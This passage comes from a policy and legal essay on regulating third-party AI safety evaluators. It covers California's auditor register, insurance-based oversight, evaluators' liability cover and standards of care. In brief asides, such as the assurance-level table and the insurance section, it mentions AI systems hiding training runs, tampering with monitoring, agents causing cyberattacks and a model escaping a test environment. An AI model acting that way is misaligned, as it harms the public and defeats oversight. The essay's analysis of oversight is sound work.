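The two acts gave the agency until January 2028 to set up the IVO scheme and until January 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing them, Newsom brought both dates forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the agency to publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, and to open the register and start issuing registration numbers by 1 December 2027.

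According to the order, the date for the register is 1 December. The analysis that Mondaq published gives that date in one passage but 1 May in another.

An executive order can require an agency to work faster, but it can't change the statutory date, 1 January 2029, on which unregistered covered audits become illegal. Auditors will therefore be able to register 13 months before they have to. Because most of the act's duties fall on "registered" auditors, an auditor that registers early would seem to accept independence rules and ten years of record-keeping that its unregistered competitors can avoid. It might still do so to impress clients.

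Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could amend or withdraw the order, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the state if the agency is late.

### The November proposals

The order also told the agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November 2026. The options it had to consider included placing IVOs inside the offices of large frontier developers and having IVOs verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

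The agency met its deadline with a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report proposes a licensing scheme in which the state would set baseline safety standards. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers' models continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that independent testing would apply at every stage of training, development and deployment.

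CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was no longer independent or competent enough. The report also recommends that legislators consider letting state officials assign evaluators to developers, so that companies would no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing a month earlier that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers because they want to be invited back.

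| | AB 1405 register | SB 813 designation | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must evaluators take part? | Yes, for compliance audits from 2029 | No | Yes, for the required testing |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No | Yes, for frontier developers |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Does the state check competence first? | No | Yes | Yes |
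| What does the state receive? | Registration details and complaints | Annual reports about the IVO | Unredacted findings |
| What can the evaluator lose? | Its registration | Its designation | Its licence |

The proposals in the last column would fix several problems with the enacted laws. An evaluator that lost its licence could no longer do any compulsory testing, and regulators who received every report could look for signs of trouble without waiting for a complaint. The proposals would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know a great deal about a false assessment.

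The proposals need the legislature's approval to become law, and legislators couldn't introduce bills until 7 December 2026. The scheme could also be weakened by the report's suggestion to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge would widen the price gap between thorough and cursory testing slightly. A fixed charge on each large developer would raise the same money without that effect.

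### Can a regulator discipline people without agreed standards?

The lack of agreed standards for AI evaluation would be as much a problem for a regulator as for a court. Under AB 1405, auditors are to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If an agency removed an evaluator for using the wrong method, half the field might be using the same one.

This objection is much weaker for plain failures than for disputed methods, as it is in a negligence claim. The agency doesn't need a theory of AI evaluation to establish that five tests never ran, or that an auditor owned shares in its client or destroyed its records. It could start by enforcing rules against such failures and leave disputed methods alone until evaluators agree on them.

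SB 813 is meant to speed up that agreement. The agency must consult existing standards, convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and revise its criteria as the technology changes. Developers' engineers know things about their models that nobody else does, so excluding them would be foolish. But they will also help decide how hard their employers' tests should be. Including rivals may reduce this conflict of interest if each company wants the others tested properly, though all of them might prefer easier tests.

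#### The cost to small evaluators

Registration can be expensive for small evaluators even when the rules are reasonable. AB 1405 limits the annual fee to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but the fee could still be high if few auditors register. Suppose the register costs $2 million a year and 20 auditors share that cost equally. Each pays $100,000, which is an eighth of the revenue of an evaluator that does two $400,000 audits a year, but only 0.25% of the revenue of a firm that does a hundred.

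A high fee would be especially hard on nonprofits and university groups, which often work without payment from developers and may be the most independent evaluators available. The agency could base the fee on revenue instead, if it decides that the act allows this. SB 813 helps a little by directing the agency to avoid duplicating work, so that audits prepared for other purposes can count if they meet its requirements.

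Fewer evaluators would also make discipline harder. If only three organisations can competently test a model's ability to help with biological weapons, suspending one might delay releases across the industry. Developers would complain, and a regulator might overlook a serious mistake. If it did, evaluators would soon notice.

#### Box-ticking

An evaluator can meet all of AB 1405's requirements for a report and still learn almost nothing about the system. It can state a narrow scope, run routine tests, list standard limitations and sign the statement. If the agency inspects the evaluator only by checking that the report has all six parts, it adds paperwork without finding out whether the evaluation was adequate.

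The PIP breast-implant scandal is a warning that licensed evaluators can still fail. TÜV Rheinland had official permission to certify medical devices, and its auditors read PIP's purchase orders, but they followed a procedure without asking whether the factory's account made sense.

A regulator of AI evaluators could adopt the duty from *Schmitt*, under which an inspector must act on evidence that something may be wrong, and add surprise checks. It might pick a published claim at random, ask for the logs the same day, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a few of the tests. Evaluators would find it harder to satisfy a check with paperwork if it repeated even a small part of the evaluation. Repeating tests requires access to the tested model, so the law would have to make developers keep old versions and let regulators use them.

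### Pressure on the public body

Letting the state discipline evaluators assumes that the state is more independent than they are. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the center's independence. A government that wants a domestic AI company to succeed may not want its safety officials to publish bad news about that company's models, or to punish an evaluator for missing problems with them.

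California has its own version of this problem, because some of the largest AI companies in the world are based there and the state benefits from their success. The governor appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency, so a change of governor could change how the agency treats these companies. Conversely, a politician who campaigns on AI safety might want the agency to make an example of an evaluator over an honest mistake.

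Lawmakers can reduce these risks by giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms, publishing its disciplinary decisions with reasons, and letting evaluators appeal to a court. AB 1405 lets an auditor contest its removal, but it doesn't require the agency to explain why it declined to investigate a complaint, so a complainant who suspects political interference will find it hard to prove.

The regulator's independence matters even more if the state assigns evaluators. At present, a developer that wants an easy evaluation has to find an evaluator willing to provide one. If officials made every assignment, the developer would only have to influence those officials. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would give officials less discretion, but a field with very few evaluators may not have enough to choose from.

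### Enforcement that needs no licence

A government can punish dishonest evaluators even if it doesn't license them. For example, prosecutors can charge someone with fraud for lying in a safety report to obtain money.

Prosecutors need strong evidence, however, and five missing sets of logs might show that a report was wrong without showing who knew. Carelessness is not normally fraud either, so a licensing body would want to act in many cases that a prosecutor could not win.

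Consumer-protection law covers part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and it doesn't always have to prove that they meant to. If an evaluator sold developers a safety seal and falsely told the public that it retested every model annually, the commission could pursue it over that claim. The commission's powers mostly cover businesses run for profit, so a true charity might fall outside them. An evaluation with an honest but careless error is also a less obvious target than a false promise in an advertisement.

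State attorneys general have similar powers. CalMatters reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of the November proposals to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. That case is against a developer, but it shows that his office is willing to sue a major AI company before the new register exists. A referral under AB 1405 would go to the same office.

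General laws apply to everyone, including evaluators whose tests don't meet the definition of a covered audit. But officials have to learn about the deception first and then build a case from nothing. A register that preserves ten years of documents and collects complaints would make those cases easier to build, even if the agency never removed an auditor.

### What the register could have done in the invented case

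In the invented case, the agency would first have to decide whether the evaluator's work was a covered AI audit. It probably was if the developer commissioned the tests to check that the safeguards in its SB 53 framework worked. If the developer only wanted to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack, the evaluator could probably have done the work without registering, and AB 1405 would not help.

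Suppose AB 1405 applies and the evaluator is registered. Its report would have broken several of the act's rules, because it left out a major limitation, presented results without any basis, and falsely stated that the audit complied with the act. The evaluator's engineer could report this and be protected from retaliation under the act. The developer's head of safety testing could also report it, but would need to rely on SB 53 or another whistleblower law for protection, because AB 1405 protects only the auditor's employees.

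The harm came 14 months after the release. If someone had complained in the first month, the agency could have demanded the logs and found five sets missing. It might then have warned the Attorney General about the developer's public safety claims, and the developer might have run the tests. AB 1405 would not have let the agency take the model off the market, or even required it to tell the hospitals that had bought access.

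If nobody complained until after the attack, the agency could cancel the evaluator's registration and refer it for prosecution. The ten-year record rule would help the victims show which tests had actually been run. They would still have to recover their $200 million from the developer, or from an evaluator that had lost its registration and had no future income to pay them with.

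## The view that insurers should do the checking

Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow at LawAI, proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the law should make developers buy liability insurance and leave most of the checking to insurers. An insurer that has promised to pay for harm loses its own money if it overlooks a false safety report and the model later hurts people, whereas a public agency that makes the same mistake does not.

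Weil objects that under the present system, a developer that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities shopped around for a favourable credit rating, and the rating agencies competed for their business by being lenient. Weil doubts the usual remedy of licensing auditors and removing the lax ones, because he thinks a government expert enough to second-guess auditors would hardly need them. This argument goes too far for plain failures such as missing logs, but it is more convincing for disputes about whether the tests were hard enough.

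Supporters of private verifiers cite Underwriters' Laboratories, which approved the fire extinguisher that injured Allen Hempstead. Weil replies that the laboratory's history strengthens the case for insurance. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building. Today manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they demand honest tests. Hempstead is a partial exception, since the extinguisher belonged to his employer. By contrast, a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model may never have been the developer's customer.

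When Weil wrote in July 2026, he believed that California's SB 813 had failed. The governor signed it in September without the liability shield that Weil had criticised, but developers will still choose and pay their verifiers.

### From compulsory cover to refusal

The proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets the minimum cover that a developer must carry, and checks that insurers are solvent and follow the normal rules of their industry.
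2. The developer applies for a policy, probably for one year, that covers its whole business and not just one model.
3. The insurer inspects the developer. It considers how much computing power went into the models, how they did in safety tests and how widely people will use them. It can employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator.
4. The insurer sets a premium, and charges more where the evidence is thin. A developer can therefore save money by letting evaluators see more.
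5. The insurer keeps watching during the year and can make further cover conditional on repairs. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, triggers a fresh assessment.
6. If the developer won't fix a serious problem, the insurer can raise the premium or refuse to renew. Because cover is compulsory, the developer then has to change its plans.

Car insurance already works a little like this. Nearly every US state makes car owners insure against injuring others, and the insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

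The evaluator would work for the insurer instead of the developer. At present, an evaluator that runs three tests but reports eight may please the developer that hired it. If an insurer had hired it, the false report would have cheated the company that has to pay for the harm. The insurer could demand the logs under its contract and sue the evaluator after paying the victims. The victims would still have to prove that the developer was liable, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes.

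### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers have been trying to price the risk of hacking for more than two decades, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think the results are discouraging. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. An unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

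AI could be worse, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that testing a live AI model for weaknesses is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. By the 1970s, he writes, nuclear insurers were estimating one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, though he finished the research before he joined it.

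The objection about leniency is harder to answer. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires because thorough inspections annoy customers, who can go to a competitor. Insurers then base most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often saves nothing. Weil argues that an insurer that charges too little will pay for it in claims. It eventually will, but a manager who wins clients with a light inspection this year may have changed jobs before the claims arrive.

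Trout says cyber insurers have recently improved by scanning customers' systems continuously and agreeing to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that crude premiums can slow a reckless industry, because they rise as companies grow. But an insurer that charges by revenue has no reason to find out whether a particular test ran.

Ending competition between insurers would be a more direct answer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) predicts that insurers will almost certainly have to pool their money to cover AI catastrophes, leaving developers no other insurer to choose. Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers own together. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want its rivals inspected properly, though all might also like lower premiums.

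A law would also have to deal with captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. If a captive satisfied the insurance requirement, the developer would again be choosing its own evaluator.

Insurers can make it harder to establish who was at fault. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If the same happened after an AI accident, an injured person would find it harder to learn what an evaluator had missed. Trout proposes that the law require more disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

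### Disasters too large to insure

No private insurer could pay for the worst possible outcomes. For comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. An insurer with that limit loses the same amount whether the harm is $300 million or $300 billion, so it has no financial reason to investigate the larger danger more carefully.

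Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. If thousands of businesses use the same model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims in a week.

Weil accepts most of this. He wants insurers to handle only the harms that private money can cover, and offers several tools for the rest:

- every frontier developer could owe a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do;
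- the government could pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism;
- courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened.

He also argues that precautions against insurable harm, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce the risk of catastrophe too. This is plausible for a model that escapes from a test environment, but less so for biological weapons, where an insurer might see no small accidents before a very large one.

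Weil admits that for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which means someone would have to check the insurers.

### An evaluator's own insurance

An evaluator can also buy its own professional indemnity insurance, which Americans usually call errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. It typically pays the cost of defending a claim as well as compensation. In many American policies the legal costs come out of the same limit, so a $5 million policy might leave $3.5 million for the victims after a long case.

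Many E&O policies also exclude bodily injury and property damage, which businesses normally cover with a separate general liability policy. That policy may exclude professional services, so an evaluator whose careless report leads to a death could be covered by neither. The invented evaluator's $5 million would reach injured people only if its policy covered physical harm.

These policies commonly exclude fraud. If they didn't, an evaluator could sell a false report and leave its insurer to pay, and honest evaluators would pay for it through higher premiums. Some policies pay for a defence until a court finds fraud, or keep covering colleagues who didn't know about it. Trout mentions that insurers can also refuse a claim over gross negligence or recklessness if it breaches the policy's terms, so an evaluator that never opened its logs might lose its cover even if it hadn't lied.

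The exclusion punishes an evaluator who lies, but it also denies insurance money to the people the lie harmed. A law could instead make the insurer pay the victims and then recover what it can from the evaluator. The insurer would usually recover very little, so it would have good reason to look for dishonesty before selling the policy.

#### Harm that appears years later

Professional indemnity policies are usually "claims-made", so the policy that pays is the one in force when somebody makes the claim, not the one in force when the evaluator did the work. Suppose an evaluator writes a careless report in January 2027, the attack comes in March 2028, and the victims sue in 2029. The claim falls under the 2029 policy, which pays only if it covers work done as far back as January 2027.

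If the evaluator closed in 2028, it may have no 2029 policy. A firm that closes can buy run-off cover for later claims, but a bankrupt one may not be able to afford it. An evaluator that stays in business can also lose cover, because its insurer can add an exclusion at any renewal. If the 2029 policy excludes AI, the evaluator may have no cover for the 2027 report, even though it was fully insured when it wrote it.

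### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Insurers have been adding such exclusions quickly. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published new forms that took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that one of them excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

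AI exclusions would hurt evaluators most in errors and omissions (E&O) policies. The insurance journalist Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions are spreading to these policies too. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An evaluator can't test a model without using it, so such a policy would cover very little of its work.

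Not every evaluator has lost its cover, however. The Insurance Services Office exclusion is optional, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that many existing policies still cover losses from AI. AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over E&O claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have started to state expressly that they cover AI. An evaluator should get a statement like that in writing before it signs a report.

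### Must an AI auditor be insured?

In the European Union, notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. Article 31 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires them to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for their assessments unless their member state assumes the liability. The act doesn't specify how much insurance is appropriate. The requirement covers only notified bodies, so it doesn't apply to an evaluator that tests a general-purpose model for a system card.

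California's AB 1405 contains no such duty, and the legislature's summary of SB 813 on CalMatters doesn't mention one. A registered auditor in California must keep its records for ten years but doesn't have to stay insured during that time. Victims could use those records to prove that an audit was careless and still find that nobody can pay them.

### How much cover would be enough?

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case is careless, not dishonest. Five tests crash, and it saves $250,000 by not checking the logs or rerunning the tests. This adds a 1% chance of $200 million of harm, so the expected cost to society is $2 million, eight times what the evaluator saves.

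The evaluator has $1 million in assets and $5 million of insurance. Even if every victim wins, together they can collect at most $6 million, and 1% of that is $60,000. The threat of liability is too small to outweigh the saving, and it would be no larger if the possible harm were $2 billion. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what it owes.

| Insurance cover | Most that victims can collect | Expected payment at a 1% risk |
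|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $6 million | $60,000 |
| $24 million | $25 million | $250,000 |
| $199 million | $200 million | $2 million |

The evaluator would need $24 million of cover, $19 million more than it has now, for the expected payment to equal the saving. It may be able to get that much, since CSIS puts the maximum cover under specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million. But the table assumes that victims always win. If they could prove their case only 41% of the time, as in the earlier example of a hospital attack, the evaluator would need about $60 million of cover.

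More cover also doesn't by itself make the evaluator careful, because the insurer bears $240,000 of the expected $250,000 and the evaluator only $10,000. If the insurer discovers that the evaluator doesn't check its logs, it can add $240,000 to the premium, and the evaluator no longer saves anything by being careless. If the insurer can't tell careful clients from careless ones, and one in ten is careless, it might add $24,000 to everybody's premium. The evaluator would then pay the same premium whether or not it checked, and would still be $240,000 better off if it didn't.

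If the evaluator lied about the tests and its insurer refused to pay, the expected payment would be only $10,000, or 1% of the evaluator's own assets, whatever the policy's limit.

Weil's proposal would make the developer's insurer responsible for the checking. If the insurer had to cover the whole $200 million, the missing tests would cost it an expected $2 million, so it would gain by paying $250,000 to have them run. If its policy limit were below $25 million, it would save money by not checking the logs.

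## What counts as a careless AI safety evaluation

An insurer can find out fairly easily that five of the eight tests never ran, but will find it much harder to judge whether an evaluator that ran all eight should have run them better. Courts and licensing agencies have the same problem. Before they can call an evaluator careless, they need a standard of care for a kind of work that hardly existed before 2023.

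### How courts find a standard of care

American and English courts generally ask what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the same position, given what people knew at the time. They compare a specialist with other competent specialists, so an evaluator that advertises expertise in biological weapons can't defend a poor biology test by pointing to what a general software tester would have done.

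Courts often start with industry custom, so an evaluator that worked the way its competitors do has good evidence that it took care. It could, for instance, show a judge the Frontier Model Forum's outline of how its member companies arrange third-party assessments. But those companies are the evaluators' customers, and they may be willing to offer less than a careful evaluator needs.

Following industry custom is not always a defence. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. A working radio would have picked up the storm warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. An AI evaluator could be held liable for the same reason if it never asked which version of the model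 it was testing, even if none of its competitors asked either.

American courts have traditionally given custom more weight when they judge doctors, since jurors can't easily second-guess a surgeon. AI evaluators will probably ask for the same treatment. Their case is weaker, because their customs are only a few years old and developers have partly dictated them. As of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Even if most evaluators let clients approve their reports, a court could find it careless to publish an approved report without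 disclosing the approval.

Hand later suggested another standard, in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. By this standard, skipping the five tests in the invented case was plainly careless, because they would have cost $250,000 and prevented an expected $2 million of harm. For a real model, though, nobody can estimate the probability with much confidence, and two honest experts might differ by a factor of a hundred.

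Courts also look at published standards, including voluntary ones. They don't usually settle the question, but an evaluator that ignored one will have to explain why. California's agency will also need such standards when it enforces AB 1405. A standard can describe excellent work as well as adequate work, and claimants may be tempted to confuse the two. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 was meant to prevent this, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A state commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and a separate "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the minimum.

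### The four AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed candidate for a standard comes from Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level defines how much the auditor can see and which errors the auditor should be able to rule out.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor should catch | What the auditor may miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, and a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only sophisticated methods reveal; anything the company hides | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
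| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Negligence and sloppiness; cherry-picked results | Problems in systems it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Accreditation, cooling-off periods between jobs, several sources of income |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and to internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | No reliance on one client and no consulting; an oversight body can inspect the audit |
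| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that evaluators could already do AAL-1 work, which they called the peak of current practice, and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The evaluator in the invented case charged $400,000, so its client paid for roughly AAL-1.

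The levels would help a court decide what an evaluator agreed to do. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them, so an auditor at that level isn't careless just because it misses a secret training run. An AAL-2 auditor is supposed to confirm that the system it examines is the one the company deploys, and to repeat a sample of the company's own tests. If it does neither, it has failed to do what the level specifically requires.

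The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the tests. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a suitable AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator that did the same work but wrote "the system cannot assist with cyberattacks" would be careless in its reporting, even though its testing was careful.

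An evaluator is also careless if it tests a company's best-behaved product and lets readers think the result applies to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers run many variants of a model, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They want each audit to list the conditions its conclusions depend on, and to lapse when those conditions change. An evaluator that states those conditions has a good defense if someone relies on its report after the developer has changed the model.

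However, the levels don't measure how well an evaluator does the work. Two evaluators can each spend three weeks querying a model, one competently and one badly, and both will call the result AAL-1. An evaluator can't move up to AAL-2 by trying harder, because the developer controls access to the model.

A claimant's lawyer would want to cite the paper because its listed authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research. But the paper states that being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim in it. It also recommends AAL-2 as a goal for the most advanced developers, not as a description of what evaluators already do. A judge who follows *The T.J. Hooper* could still hold an evaluator to parts of AAL-2, starting with those that take little effort, such as checking the version.

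### Standards that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation in its standard, AEF-1. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator needs to be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally to examine its internal workings. It also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

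SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters and tells readers which configurations it received. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. It discloses whether the developer paid, and it won't let developers redact results for being unfavourable. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions private, so developers can't prepare for them, and by publishing corrections when it finds a mistake.

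SecureBio promises to do this in every assessment, so a claimant could hold it to that promise. This risk may discourage other evaluators from making such promises. But a court is unlikely to excuse carelessness because an evaluator made no promise, and clients may prefer an evaluator that has made one.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. By October 2026 it had more than 200 signatories, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They want these evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have the same access as the company's own safety employees. They also say an evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, take payment that depends on its findings, or do other significant business with the developer. Apollo Research, which sells a monitoring tool, could have trouble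 meeting the last condition if a large developer became an important customer. The letter also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would give a court something to compare a careless report with.

The letter describes what the signatories want from developers, so it is poor evidence of what evaluators normally get. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed in October.

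Still, Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, which is closer to AAL-2 than most earlier work. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's published terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't report what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This seems a reasonable way to divide the blame for poor access, because an evaluator shouldn't have to answer for information it asked for and couldn't get, as long as it tells readers what is missing.

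AEF-1 is weaker on independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also complains that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one, and that it can't stop a developer from using future access as a reward. AB 1405 bans auditors from negotiating for jobs with a client during an audit, so an evaluator could follow AEF-1 and still break California law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they are less likely to grow too comfortable with one developer.

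The people who wrote these standards would also be the obvious expert witnesses. Conrad Stosz, AEF-1's first-named author, chairs the Forum and heads governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An earlier post, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce. The field is so small that almost any expert will have worked with the defendant, competed with it or shared its funders. Stosz's and Dattani's ties do not suggest that either man would mislead a court.

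Adan and colleagues make a different objection, that well-resourced organisations wrote most of the standards. A university group in Nairobi might do honest and competent work without the computing power that AEF-1 assumes. It would be unfair to call the group careless for that reason alone, though it should say which tests it lacked the resources to repeat.

### What an accountant would have to do

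Accountants have had much longer to work out how to describe a partial check. Under the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an accountant can offer a client three main services:

- In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether a claim is correct. This provides "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute.
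- In a review, the accountant does less, mostly by asking questions and analysing figures, and reports only whether anything suggested that the claim was wrong. This provides "limited assurance".
- With agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out specific checks that the client has accepted as suitable, and reports the findings without giving an opinion.

The accountant generally has to be independent of the client for all three. In an examination, the client's written assurances can't replace other evidence. If the client withholds too much, the accountant has to qualify the opinion, decline to give one, or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have AI auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

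Under these standards, an accountant also shouldn't take on the work unless suitable criteria exist, meaning criteria that would lead competent people to similar conclusions. "The model failed all 200 attempts" meets this requirement, but "The model is safe to release" meets it only if somebody first defines an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it.

Much of what AI evaluators do today resembles agreed-upon procedures. If a court treated it that way, the evaluator would have to run the promised tests properly and report exactly what happened, but would not have to vouch for the model. Evaluators could accept this standard, and a judge could apply it without settling any scientific disputes. But it would let the client choose easy tests, as critics thought HireVue had done with its narrow audit. An evaluator that knows the tests are too easy to support the developer's planned claim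 should at least say so in the report.

### Failures that records can prove

Some failures are easy to judge under any of these standards. If an evaluator reports eight tests but ran only three, a jury doesn't need an expert to explain why that is wrong. The evaluator's logs would show which tests were run, and AB 1405 would require registered auditors to keep those logs for ten years for covered audits.

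Testing the wrong version of a model is almost as clear a case of carelessness. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator a version in March, retrains the model in April and releases it in May with the March results. If each version has an identifier, the evaluator does its part by putting it in the report, where anyone with access to the developer's records can see the mismatch. An evaluator that writes only the product's name makes it possible for the developer to mislead people.

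An evaluator has also failed if it knew of an important limitation and left it out of its report. Records can prove this by showing what the evaluator knew. For example, an email might show that the developer refused to provide a version of the model without safeguards, while the published report omits this. Adding the missing sentence takes little effort, so it is hard to think of a good excuse for leaving it out.

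Altered thresholds are a little harder to judge. Suppose the test plan treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in 20% of attempts. The model succeeds in 24%, but the report gives the threshold as 25%. The evaluator may have had a legitimate reason for the change, such as discovering that some tasks gave away the answer. In that case, it should have published both thresholds and the reason. Giving a dated copy of the plan to someone outside the company before testing begins would settle most disputes about altered thresholds.

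Some of these failures are worse than careless. An evaluator that changes a threshold to please a client and hides the change may have committed fraud.

### Failures that experts will argue about

It is much harder to judge an evaluator that ran every test and still missed a dangerous ability. The usual explanation is weak elicitation, meaning the evaluator didn't do enough to draw out what the model could do. It may have given the model poor instructions or too few tools, or stopped too soon.

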